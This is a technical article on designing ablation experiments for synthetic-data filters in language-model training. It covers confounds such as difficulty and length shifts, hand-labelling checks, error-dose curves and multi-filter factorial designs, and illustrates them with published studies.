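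The developer can also correct the mix by reweighting the filtered set, counting each hard answer three times so that hard and easy problems have equal weight in training. This adds no new information about hard problems, and the model trains on the same 7,500 hard answers more often, which raises the risk of memorizing them.

The tightest control takes every problem with at least one right and one wrong answer, and puts a right answer in one arm and a wrong answer in the other. The arms then contain the same problems in the same proportions, and only the answers differ. But this excludes problems that the generator always solves or never solves. In the invented pool, about 2,050 easy problems and 4,150 hard ones would have both kinds of answer after five attempts, so about two-thirds of the paired set would be hard. The result applies to that mix, not to the pool or the filtered set.

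Pairing also can't test how the filter affects problems that the generator never solves, where the choice is between a wrong answer and no example. A developer can test this with another arm that trains on the filtered set plus one rejected answer to each problem that lost all its answers. In the invented pool, this would add only about 840 examples to 30,000, so the effect would probably be too small to see unless the generator failed much more often.

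### The Cohere experiments on synthetic code

Researchers at Cohere, a language model company, have measured several of these effects separately. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter base model, Command 7B. Each arm had 70,000 synthetic programming examples, the only part of the data that varied. All arms also had the same 70,000 competition-style examples from public collections and the same small portion of non-code instructions.

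DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic problems, their solutions and the unit tests, which are short programs that run a solution on chosen inputs and check its output. Gureja and colleagues trained each arm with three seeds and averaged the results. The score is the percentage of problems the model solves on the first attempt, averaged over six coding benchmarks. Every arm has the same number of examples, so the differences can't come from a loss of data.

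One experiment varied how many tests a solution had to pass, from one to four. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. Each added test should remove some wrong solutions, so a filter that changed only correctness would probably not lower the score.

To see what else had changed, Gureja and colleagues had Command A, another Cohere model, rate the difficulty of the problems in each set from 1 to 5. The more tests they required, the fewer hard problems remained. They suggest that the stricter filters also rejected good solutions to hard problems because the tests were weak. A human review of a sample of the tests supports this.

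They then varied the difficulty directly. Both arms had 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard and 40% easy. To find enough hard problems, they accepted any solution that passed at least 60% of its tests. The model trained on the harder mix scored 6 points higher on average.

This is twice the gain from the second test. The arms' hard shares differ by 20 percentage points, close to the 25 that the perfect verifier removes from the invented pool. A composition shift of this size could therefore hide a real benefit from more accurate answers. The harder arm probably also had more wrong solutions, since a loose threshold admits more errors where errors are common, so hard problems may add even more than 6 points. However, a language model assigned the difficulty labels, and the problems it rates as hard may differ in other ways, such as solution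 length.

The threshold experiments varied the share of tests that a solution had to pass, from 10% to 100%. In most programming languages, a threshold of 60% to 80% produced a better model than requiring solutions to pass every test. Lower thresholds admit more wrong solutions, but they also admit correct solutions that failed a faulty test, and probably more hard problems. The experiments can't show which of these produced the gain, because the set of problems changed with the threshold.

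The benefit of a looser threshold depended on the quality of the tests. Gureja and colleagues generated three kinds:

- Minimal tests, which the model wrote after seeing only the problem.
- Structured tests, which it wrote after also seeing a solution and the existing tests, with instructions to cover rare inputs.
- Contrastive tests, which it wrote to make at least one of several candidate solutions fail.

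On LBPP, a benchmark of relatively hard problems, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% reduced the score by half a point with the minimal tests but raised it by a point with the structured tests. It also helped with the contrastive tests. A solution that fails one of a few simple tests is probably wrong, but one that passes most of a demanding set may be nearly right. These effects are small, and improving the tests helped more than changing the threshold. With the threshold at 100%, moving from minimal to structured tests raised the average score over all six benchmarks by 3 points, and contrastive tests added one more.

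Gureja and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that chose one solution from the attempts at each problem. The two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 49% of their selections, and about a third of each judge's selections matched those made by the structured tests. Models trained on the three selections were about equally good. When a problem has several plausible solutions, which one a filter keeps may not matter much.

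The earlier experiments did not isolate the effect of correctness, so the last one used two DeepSeek-V3 solutions for each of about 41,000 problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions, so correct answers did train a better model when the problems were held fixed.

The passing solutions in these pairs passed 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones 5%. The 3-point difference therefore comes from comparing code that mostly works with code that hardly works. Most threshold decisions concern solutions in between, and the pairs provide little evidence about those. The paper also acknowledges that the pairs cover only problems for which DeepSeek-V3 could write both kinds of solution, and that getting both is difficult for hard problems.

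### When wrong answers train a better model

Several studies report that wrong answers are useful training data, and some found them more useful than correct ones. These results seem less surprising once the comparison accounts for problem difficulty.

Ahmad and colleagues ran unit tests on 445,618 solutions to programming-contest problems. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all the solutions, on the 151,251 that passed every test, and on an equal number that failed every test. They evaluated the trained models on CodeContests and on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

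| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passed every test | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher than the model trained on passing ones. The two sets are the same size, so size can't explain the gap. The model trained on passing solutions also scored 7.1 points lower than the model trained on the full data. Having less data can't explain much of that drop, because the model trained on the equally small set of failing solutions lost only 1.8 points.

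Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions belonged to harder problems. The Cohere results suggest how this could reverse the ranking. If a harder mix of problems is worth about 6 points and correct answers about 3, a model trained on wrong solutions to harder problems should score higher than one trained on correct solutions to easier ones. Those figures come from another model and other data, so they can't be carried over exactly, but their direction is consistent with the result. Ahmad and colleagues had difficulty levels for their problems, so they could have drawn failing solutions with the same mix of levels as the passing ones. Without that comparison, the experiment supports their decision to keep hard problems even when the solutions are wrong, but it doesn't show that a wrong solution is better than a right one to the same problem.

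Filtering also hurt in *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains reasoning models to reason more briefly on easy problems. The training data are about 1,000 of the model's own reasoning traces, 421 of which led to the correct answer. The model trained on all the traces scored 50.0% on AIME25, a set of mathematics contest problems, compared with 43.3% for the model trained on only the correct ones. On HMMT25, from another contest, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that traces with wrong answers still teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking steps.

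Filtering changed more than the correctness of the answers. The filtered set has fewer than half as many examples as the full set, so ten passes in batches of eight would take about 526 training steps instead of 1,250. Correct answers also came disproportionately from easier problems with shorter traces. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set but only 8,300 in the filtered one. Training on a random sample of 421 traces would have shown how much of the gap comes from having less data.

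Each test also has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. In the same ablation, Fan and colleagues replaced the labels that mark the parts of a trace with arbitrary words, which raised the AIME25 score by 6.6 points and lowered the HMMT25 score by 10. They describe the result as comparable, although the AIME25 change is about as large as the gap between filtered and unfiltered data on that test.

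Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched comparison in *Shape of Thought*. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, then tried to pick one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong final answer for every problem. They trained smaller models on each set, and on human-written solutions where available. The scores below are Gemma-2-2B's best test accuracy at any point in training. MATH is a harder mathematics benchmark than GSM8K, MBPP tests writing short Python programs, and Countdown involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target.

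| Task | Examples per synthetic set | Human-written | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 594 | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MATH | about 6,000 | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MBPP | 354 | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown | 7,131 | | 36% | 16% |

The paper emphasizes that training on wrong synthetic solutions works better than training on correct human ones. It attributes this to synthetic text being closer to what the small model would write itself, and to the many sound steps in solutions with wrong final answers. But that comparison changes who wrote the text as well as whether it is correct, and filtering doesn't involve choosing between human and synthetic data. The last two columns are the relevant ones for a filtering ablation, and there the correct synthetic solutions beat the wrong ones on three of the four tasks, including by 20 points on Countdown.

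On GSM8K, training on correct or wrong solutions gave about equal results, but the two sets were not matched by problem. The generator rarely got these problems wrong, so Chandra and colleagues had only 594 wrong solutions, which they compared with 594 drawn at random from the 6,913 correct ones. The wrong solutions presumably belong to harder problems, which would give that set an advantage. On MBPP, where 250 of the 354 problems were the same in both sets, training on correct solutions gave better results for all three of the small models tested.

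In a further experiment, Chandra and colleagues varied the amount of error directly by having the generator write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixing these with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% with a quarter flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when every solution was flawed. Training on the ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as training on the set with a quarter flawed.

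Ordinary wrong solutions probably do this well because many are nearly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions from the generator and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with correct answers, and four of those had faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. A filter that checks final answers therefore keeps some bad reasoning and discards some that is mostly good, so the trained models differ less than they would if the filter checked the reasoning itself.

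The largest gain from verification at equal size comes from the X-Coder paper. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 64,000 raw solutions and on 64,000 verified ones. It scored 47.0 on LiveCodeBench with the raw solutions and 53.4 with the verified ones, a gain of 6.4 points. In the paper's main results, the score of a model this size has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points on the same benchmark, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

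Their verification compares the answers to a task and chooses the best one instead of accepting or rejecting each answer alone. Two strong models write several solutions to each task, and the program runs all of them on the same test inputs. The most common output for each input becomes the expected one. The solution that best matches these outputs, with extra weight on difficult inputs, goes into the training set. A task can therefore stay in the training set even if no solution is perfect, which avoids much of the shift towards easy problems.

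Wu and colleagues dropped about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5 failed every test on them, reasoning that these tasks were probably unclear or underspecified. If the raw arm had the same 64,000 tasks as the verified arm, the 6.4-point gain measures only the effect of the choice of solution. If the raw arm included some of the dropped tasks, the gain also includes the effect of removing them.

Verifying 200,000 examples took 1.6 million reasoning traces, eight for each example kept, and 24 million program runs. The same compute could have produced many more unverified examples, and the comparison of 64,000 with 64,000 doesn't show which set would train the better model. It does show that verification can help a good deal when it preserves the range of tasks. By contrast, the OpenCodeReasoning filter, which only kept passing solutions, lowered the score.

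### Length and class balance as hidden criteria

Besides difficulty, the property that a filter most often selects unintentionally is probably length. Hard problems tend to need long answers, so a correctness filter that removes hard problems also reduces the average answer length. Removing rambling wrong answers reduces it further. Matching the arms on difficulty removes only the first effect, so the arms can still differ in length even when their answers are paired by problem.

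Wu and colleagues trained one model on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another on shorter traces from a Qwen model, using the same 200,000 tasks. After three passes over the data, the model trained on long traces scored 42.9 on LiveCodeBench and the other scored 35.0. After eight passes, the scores were 60.3 and 43.1. The traces came from different generators, so length may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that a filter that shortens traces could harm the trained model more than the improved accuracy helps it. The gap also widened with more training, so a short training run can understate the value of long examples.

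In one study of ordinary instructions, response length alone was a surprisingly good filter. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of 52,000 examples. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of other models. A score of 0 means a model lost every comparison, 1 means a draw, and 2 means it won every comparison. The model trained on the longest responses scored 1.45 against a model trained on the full dataset and 1.41 against one trained on 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highly. A model trained on the 1,000 examples with the shortest responses scored 0.15 against the model trained on the full dataset.

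The judge, GPT-4, may have preferred answers just because they were longer. Shen checked 50 of the wins by hand and found four in which GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length changed few verdicts. The model also did slightly better than the others on tests that don't reward long text, averaging 49.9, compared with 47.9 for random selection. But Diddee and Ippolito, who used other tests and measures, found that selecting the longest responses didn't consistently beat random selection.

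Selecting by length alone also changed the mix of tasks. In Shen's 1,000 longest examples, 70% of the instructions used the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", so the set was mostly writing tasks.

An LLM judge that favors detailed answers may mostly be selecting long ones. A developer can test this by adding an arm that selects the same number of examples by length alone. If that arm matches the judge's selection, the judge has probably added little beyond a preference for long answers, and the developer can save the cost of running it.

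Filtering explicitly by length or difficulty can also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues started with answers that had passed a correctness check, then either removed very short examples or filtered by difficulty, using the success rate of earlier attempts. The average score was 55.2 with neither filter, 54.2 with the length filter and 51.3 with the difficulty filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to less variety in the answers. That may be right, but both filters also reduced the number of examples, and the comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size.

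Class balance matters when the answers fall into a few categories and the filter ranks examples by a score. In *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether the activity of one gene goes up, goes down or stays unchanged when an experiment disturbs another. Most genes stay unchanged. Laboratory measurements are expensive, so the researchers had no answer key for filtering. They scored each of 48,000 synthetic reasoning traces by how certain the generator seemed, based on the agreement among repeated attempts and the probability it gave to its own text.

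One way to use such a score is to keep the most certain 10% of all traces. But the generator is more certain of some answers than others, so a single cut-off can remove nearly all the examples of a class. When Stoisser and colleagues tried this, the remaining examples scored only 0.12 on genes that stay unchanged, using a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms (1 is perfect). Keeping the most certain 10% within each class instead gave 0.31. Overall accuracy was 0.16 with the single cut-off and 0.25 with separate ones. These figures appear to describe the retained examples, not a model trained on them, so they measure the damage to the data but not its effect on training.

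Stoisser and colleagues trained a model on data they had filtered class by class. It reached 0.57 accuracy, against 0.52 for a model trained on the full pool and 0.48 for one trained on a random 10%. The filter kept the same share of every class, so the random 10% had about the same balance of classes, and the 9-point gain over it can't come from a change in that balance. Keeping the same share of each group would also control for difficulty or topic, with any filter that ranks examples by a score. It doesn't work with a verifier that only passes or fails each answer, because a group of hard problems may have too few passing answers to fill its share.

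## Checking what the filter removes

Even when a developer matches the filtered and control sets on size and difficulty, the model trained on the filtered set may do no better than the control model. If the comparison is precise enough to detect a difference worth having, three explanations remain. The filter may be inaccurate, leaving almost as many errors in the filtered set as in the control set. The pool may have had few errors to begin with. Or the filter may have removed many errors that would not have harmed the model. The developer would need to repair an inaccurate filter, but could drop one that removes nothing important. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the trained models' scores, but can find out by labelling some of the data and running one more experiment.

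### What an imperfect filter leaves in

So far the invented pool has had a perfect verifier. If the filter instead passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, it keeps 28,500 of the 30,000 correct answers and 4,000 of the 20,000 wrong ones, or 32,500 in total. About 12% of the filtered set is still wrong, compared with 40% of the pool.

Two numbers describe the filter's accuracy. Precision is the share of kept answers that are correct, here 88%. Recall is the share of all correct answers that the filter keeps, here 95%. Neither is enough alone, since a filter that kept everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of only 60%. If a share *e* of the pool is wrong, and the filter passes a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, the share of wrong answers after filtering is

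*eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this comes to *e*, so the filter has only made the dataset smaller. The table compares the filter above with a poor one, and with an equally accurate one applied to a cleaner pool.

| | Accurate filter, many errors | Inaccurate filter, many errors | Accurate filter, few errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool that is wrong | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Correct answers passed | 95% | 70% | 95% |
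| Wrong answers passed | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Answers kept | 32,500 | 33,000 | 45,625 |
| Kept answers that are wrong | 12% | 36% | 1% |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 9% | 53% | 54% |

Checking a filter requires reading both the answers it rejects and the answers it keeps. The keep rate is nearly the same for the inaccurate filter (66%) and the accurate one (65%), so a developer can't use it to tell them apart. In a clean pool, even a good filter rejects more correct answers than wrong ones, because it has so many more correct answers to misjudge. A developer who reads only the rejected answers and finds that half are fine will probably blame the filter, even though it may be accurate.

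### Labelling kept and rejected answers by hand

The most direct check is for a person to judge samples of the kept and rejected answers. The developer might draw 200 of each, shuffle them together, and give them to someone who can't see the filter's decisions. Drawing from each group separately matters when the filter rejects few answers. KARL's judge flagged 5.8%, and at that rate a random sample of 200 would include only about 12 rejected answers.

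Suppose the labeller finds 25 wrong answers among the 200 kept and 17 correct ones among the 200 rejected. Scaling each figure up to the size of its group, the developer estimates that the kept set contains about 4,060 wrong answers (12.5% of 32,500) and that the filter removed about 1,490 correct ones (8.5% of 17,500). The filter therefore keeps about 95% of the correct answers, which is its recall. With 200 labels, the error rate of the kept set is uncertain by about 4.6 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 12% from 36% or 1%, but not to choose between two similar filters.

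People make mistakes too, so a second labeller should repeat part of the work. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If the two labellers agree on a share *p* of the items and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Gureja and colleagues did this kind of check on the synthetic unit tests in their Cohere pipeline. They took 300 Python solutions, 200 that had passed the minimal tests and 100 that had failed. Junior programmers judged whether each set of tests was correct and complete, then wrote more tests for unusual inputs and error handling. Two senior programmers reviewed the juniors' tests and fixed or extended them. The researchers then ran every solution against the synthetic, junior and senior tests.

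The junior and senior experts' tests agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77. The synthetic tests agreed with the experts' tests barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.07. The junior experts' tests accepted 49% of the solutions that the synthetic tests had rejected.

If both figures come from the same expert tests, they imply that only about 57% of the accepted solutions passed those tests. A filter like that hardly changes the data. In a pool of 50,000 with a keep rate of 60%, it would lower the error rate from about 46% to about 43%, so a null result in training would not be surprising.

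The experts judged 53.6% of the synthetic test sets correct but incomplete, and only 21% both correct and complete. Incomplete tests can let wrong solutions pass, but they don't explain why good solutions fail, because a correct test never fails a correct solution. If a rejected solution passes the experts' tests, either the synthetic test was wrong or the experts missed the fault. Wrong tests probably cause a disproportionate share of rejections, since they fail almost every correct solution. They aren't the only problem, though, because kappa was still only 0.09 on the problems whose synthetic tests the experts judged correct.

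The review has two limits. The experts looked for error handling that a problem may not have asked for, so some solutions that failed their tests could still be good training examples. The review also covered only the minimal tests, the weakest of the team's three kinds.

### Quality scores and training results

Labelling by hand is slow, so developers often rely on an automatic quality score instead. They then need to check whether higher-scoring data trains a better model.

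*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a 2026 Hugging Face study by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, compared web pages that a classifier had rated from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The researchers trained small models from scratch on about 21 billion tokens each and averaged the results over 12 benchmarks. Models trained on pages rated 4 or 5 scored 11.82, and those trained on pages rated 0 or 1 scored 8.83, so the classifier separates the extremes. It doesn't identify the best training text, though, since DCLM, a web dataset that other researchers curated differently, gave 13.77.

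Niklaus and colleagues then had a small model rewrite the high-scoring pages in various formats, and trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. Rewriting the pages as math problems gave 15.31, while rewriting them as textbook-style passages of facts gave 11.81. The source pages had the same range of scores in both cases, so those scores couldn't have predicted the gap. The rewrites could be scored instead, but a classifier that ranks web pages well may not rank rewrites well.

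In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) compared quality scores for synthetic text with the performance of classifiers trained using it. The classifiers assigned labels from a set of 64 to patents on technology for disabled people, and six open models wrote the synthetic documents. Three LLM judges scored 16,000 of these documents for plausibility, novelty and fit to their labels. The correlation with the classifiers' F1, a measure that combines missed labels and false alarms (1 is perfect), was 0.24 for the overall score, 0.13 for plausibility and 0.58 for fit to the labels.

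Yousefiramandi and Cooney give two reasons why even the fit to the labels was a weak guide. The six generators' averages all lay between 4.27 and 4.42 out of 5, which left little variation to predict from. The judges also saw one document at a time, so they couldn't notice when a whole collection was repetitive. A third reason for caution is the very small sample of six generators. If the correlations are across generators, 0.58 could easily arise by chance, and a real relationship could still produce a correlation as low as 0.24.

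The same study found that the correlation between a quality measure and the gain from synthetic data can change sign as the amount of real data changes. One measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far a synthetic collection is from real patents. With only 165 real patents to train on, its correlation with the gain was +0.95, so the less realistic collections helped more. With 1,409 real patents, the correlation was −0.73. The positive correlation was mostly an effect of quantity, because the generators produced 50 to 70 times as many documents when writing from scratch as when paraphrasing real patents, and the documents written from scratch were less realistic. A developer should therefore test a quality score at the data size where the filter will run.

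In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) built a filter called FROST that scores each synthetic example during training by whether learning from it would push the model's weights in the same direction as recent real examples do. In a test on image classification, they continued training from one saved model on synthetic batches with low, middling or high scores. The high-scoring batches gave the best accuracy early on, but after 30 steps their accuracy was 57.20%, against 59.94% for the middling ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples can therefore be worse than keeping those with middling scores.

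### Adding errors in known doses

Hand labels measure how many errors the filter removed, but not whether those errors would have hurt the trained model. To test that, the developer can make several copies of a clean training set, replacing, say, 0%, 12%, 25% and 40% of the correct answers with wrong ones. Training a model on each copy gives a dose curve, which shows how performance changes with the error rate. For the invented pool, the performance gap between the models trained on the 12% and 40% copies estimates how much the imperfect filter helps by removing wrong answers, apart from its other effects.

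Each wrong answer should replace a correct answer to the same problem, so that every copy of the data has the same size and the same mix of problems. In the invented pool, about 6,200 problems have both a right and a wrong answer, so a 12% dose would be about 740 wrong answers. These should come from the 16,000 wrong answers that the filter rejects, because only those bear on what the filter is worth, and the 4,000 that get past it may be subtler.

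The benefit of filtering can vary several-fold with the kind of error removed. In experiments by Chandra and colleagues, deliberately flawed solutions did far more damage than ordinary wrong ones. Interpolating between the shares they tested on MATH suggests that cutting the flawed share from 40% to 12% would gain about 5 points. If the damage from ordinary errors grows in proportion to their share, the same cut would gain only about 1 point. A developer who tests tolerance with deliberately flawed solutions will therefore overestimate how much the filter helps.

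Wu and colleagues came close to a dose experiment at Meta, with a system that predicts whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase or another action. Privacy limits hide which advertisement led to some purchases, so the researchers made synthetic examples by pairing these purchases with advertisements the buyer had probably seen. Nobody can verify the pairings, so an unknown share of them are wrong. The synthetic pool is about a third the size of the real data.

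Adding a random 30% of the synthetic pool to the training data raised the prediction error by 0.023% relative to a model trained only on real data. Adding 70% raised it by 0.118%, and adding the whole pool raised it by 0.211%. A change of 0.02% counts as significant in this business. The last 30% of the pool raised the error about four times as much as the first 30%. Because the error grew faster than the amount of synthetic data, a filter that removes half the errors may bring more than half the benefit.

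Together, the labels and the dose curve narrow down what a null result means.

| What the checks show | Likely reading of the null result |
|---|---|
| The kept set has nearly the same error rate as the pool | The filter is inaccurate. |
| The pool has few errors | The filter had little to remove. |
| The filter removes many errors, and the dose curve is flat over that range | Training tolerates these errors. |
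| The filter removes many errors, and the dose curve is steep over that range | Correctness helped, but something else cancelled the gain, such as lost data or a shift in the mix of problems. |

### Pipelines with several filters

Most pipelines have several filters, and a developer may want to know which are worth keeping. One method removes one filter at a time from the full pipeline. Another starts with no filters and adds one at a time. A full factorial experiment trains a model for each combination of filters. The three methods can give different answers.

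| How the filters relate | Neither filter | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary: each catches different errors | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 |
| Redundant: both catch the same errors | 50 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Idle: neither catches anything harmful | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Interdependent: neither helps alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 |

Removing one filter from the full pipeline lowers the score by 2 points if the filters are complementary but has no effect if they are redundant or idle. Removal therefore can't distinguish redundant filters, which matter a great deal as a pair, from idle ones. Adding one filter to the raw data has no effect if the filters are idle or interdependent. Filters are interdependent if, for example, a judge misreads badly formatted answers and works properly only after a formatting rule has removed them. The factorial design distinguishes all four cases because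 it tests every combination of the filters.

The number of arms in the factorial design doubles with each filter, so four filters need 16 arms. Testing only the full pipeline and the removal of each filter takes five. An intermediate design has ten arms, with the full pipeline, no filters, each filter removed in turn, and each filter alone. In all these designs, the arms with more filters end up with less data, so the developer should cut every arm's dataset to the size of the smallest.

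### The patent pipeline

Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested their filtering pipeline by removing one stage at a time. The full pipeline rejected very short documents, near-copies of real patents and near-copies of other synthetic documents, and it checked for documents stuffed with label names. They trained 48 classifiers for each of the five versions of the pipeline, 240 in total, across four generators, two data sizes, two ways of writing the documents and three seeds. The average F1 was 0.558 with every stage in place and 0.558 or 0.559 with any one stage removed.

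They conclude that the stages are complementary and that the pipeline as a whole matters more than any one stage, but the result doesn't support this. If each stage caught harmful documents that the others missed, removing a stage should have lowered the score. An unchanged score is consistent with stages that are redundant or have no effect. Telling these apart would require an arm with no filter, which the study didn't train. That arm would have taken 48 more runs, far fewer than the 768 of a full factorial.

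Some of the study's other figures suggest that the stages removed little. A related check for near-copies of the validation and test patents removed only 0.3% to 0.8% of each generator's documents. At the smallest data size, that is at most about 200 of some 25,000 documents written from scratch. A larger share of the paraphrases was lost. Of 495 requests at that size, 389 to 435 produced a document that survived, though some of the missing ones may be failed generations.

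The test may also have been too insensitive to detect a useful filtering stage. When the researchers replaced all the synthetic text with repeated copies of the 165 real patents, their patent-specific classifier scored 0.678, compared with 0.702 for the best synthetic data. If replacing all the text lowered the score by only 0.024, changing one document in a hundred is unlikely to have a visible effect. With the same classifier, paraphrases at the smallest size scored zero for every generator, so any such runs in the ablation would have stayed at zero whatever the filters did. The other main classifier was much more sensitive, scoring 0.354 with the copies and 0.622 with the best synthetic data, so this objection is weaker if the ablation used that one.

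The same study tried an extra filter, a classifier that kept only the documents most like real patents. It did not improve the result at any of the three cut-offs. Yousefiramandi and Cooney's explanation is that the earlier rules had already captured any signal of quality, but the removal test gives no sign that those rules had an effect. The simpler explanation is that these documents contained little worth filtering out.

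A developer can often tell redundant filters from idle ones without training anything. Pipelines usually run their stages in sequence, so a later stage never receives the documents an earlier one rejected. Running every stage on every document and recording all the results shows how much the stages overlap. If one stage rejects 3,000 documents and another rejects 2,000, with 1,800 in common, the two are largely redundant. Two stages that each reject 50 documents out of 25,000 are close to idle, at least in volume.

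### Filters whose removal hurts

Removal tests are more informative when the score falls. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to use software libraries too new to be in its original training data. A larger model wrote programming tasks about each library, along with reference answers and step-by-step reasoning. A task filter discarded tasks whose reference answers called functions that don't exist or gave them the wrong number of arguments. A reasoning filter then discarded reasoning that a language model judged inconsistent with the reference answer, or that failed the same function-call check.

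The researchers removed each filter in turn and trained Qwen3-14B-Base. The scores are the percentage of test tasks the model solved on the first attempt.

| Library | Both filters | No task filter | No reasoning filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| sqlgen (C++) | 22.2 | 15.2 | 19.0 |
| reaction (C++) | 29.1 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Hexi (C++) | 47.2 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| LEANN (Python) | 55.2 | 39.1 | 50.2 |

The 16.1-point loss on LEANN is about ten of its 64 test tasks, so the task filter there almost certainly did something that the reasoning filter couldn't replace. The smallest losses are much weaker evidence. The half-point drop on Hexi is less than one task, and the share of Hexi programs that compiled rose by 1.7 points without the reasoning filter. Ou and colleagues say that every stage contributes non-trivially. The results support this for sqlgen and LEANN but hardly for the other two.

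The filters overlap because the reasoning filter repeats the check on function calls and tends to reject solutions to tasks with a wrong reference answer. A test that removes only the task filter may therefore understate its value. An arm without either filter would have measured by how much.

The variation between libraries fits the idea that a filter helps more when there is more to remove. Ou and colleagues argue that sqlgen and LEANN are larger and more complex, so the generator invents more false details about them. That is plausible for sqlgen, which has 213 files. LEANN has only 14 files, fewer than either of the other two, although its functions depend on more of the surrounding code. The share of tasks the filter rejected for each library would test the idea more directly than library size does.

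### A factorial that isn't quite one

The FROST paper trained models with all four on/off combinations of two filters. The batch gate accepts a batch of synthetic examples if its average score is close to or moderately above the recent norm. The sample filter drops individual examples with unusual scores. The table gives the results for the advertising system, again as the change in prediction error relative to training on real data alone.

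| Synthetic data used | Share dropped | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0% | +0.211% |
| Batch gate only | 70% | +0.074% |
| Sample filter only | 54% | +0.036% |
| Both | 36% | −0.096% |

The batch gate alone reduces the error by 0.137, and the sample filter alone reduces it by 0.175. Together they reduce it by 0.307, almost exactly the sum of the two (0.312), so the filters look complementary.

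The batch gate does a different job in the combined system than it does alone. Alone, it discards every batch outside its range. In the combined system, it sends those batches to the sample filter, which keeps their good examples, and it exempts the other batches from sample filtering. The combined system drops only 36%, whereas simply stacking the two filters would drop at least the 70% that the batch gate drops alone. Because of this difference, the fact that the two filters' effects add up neatly doesn't show that they catch different errors, though it does support Wu and colleagues' claim that the combined rule works better than either rule alone.

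Dropping a random 70% of the synthetic data raised the error by only 0.023%, less than the batch gate alone did at the same drop rate. The gate's apparent improvement over using all the data came from using less of a noisy pool. The sample filter alone was probably a little better than random removal. Random removal wasn't tested at the sample filter's drop rate of 54%, but the results at 30% and 70% suggest it would raise the error by about 0.06%. The full system did far better than random removal at either tested rate. It also beat random removal on the public tests, where Wu and colleagues matched the drop rates exactly, by 0.36 to 1.26 points on images and by 1.6 points on turning questions into database queries.

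### Filters that change different behaviours

Some filters appear to do nothing only because the developer measured the wrong thing. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve contest mathematics and write proofs, using reasoning traces written by a larger model. When the larger model got stuck, a third model with access to a reference solution cut the trace back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, and the larger model continued from there. This produced 2,130 finished traces.

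The researchers then added two filters, one after the other. A fault filter removed 121 traces with mechanical defects, mostly damage from automatic shortening. A hint filter removed another 219 traces in which the writer had received the strongest hints and still made no progress. Before looking at the results, the researchers predicted that the fault filter would raise the number of excellent proofs and that the hint filter would mainly help the model finish its answers instead of looping. Graders scored each proof from 0 to 7.

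| Training set | Traces | Contest accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Fault filter | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Fault and hint filters | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

The number of excellent proofs rose from 25 to 41 with the fault filter, although the filter seems slightly harmful if judged only by the mean proof score. Adding the hint filter barely changed the scores, but the number of proof attempts that the model finished without being cut off rose from 820 to 927. Among the unfinished attempts, the share stuck in repetition fell from 80% to 70%. Both changes match the predictions.

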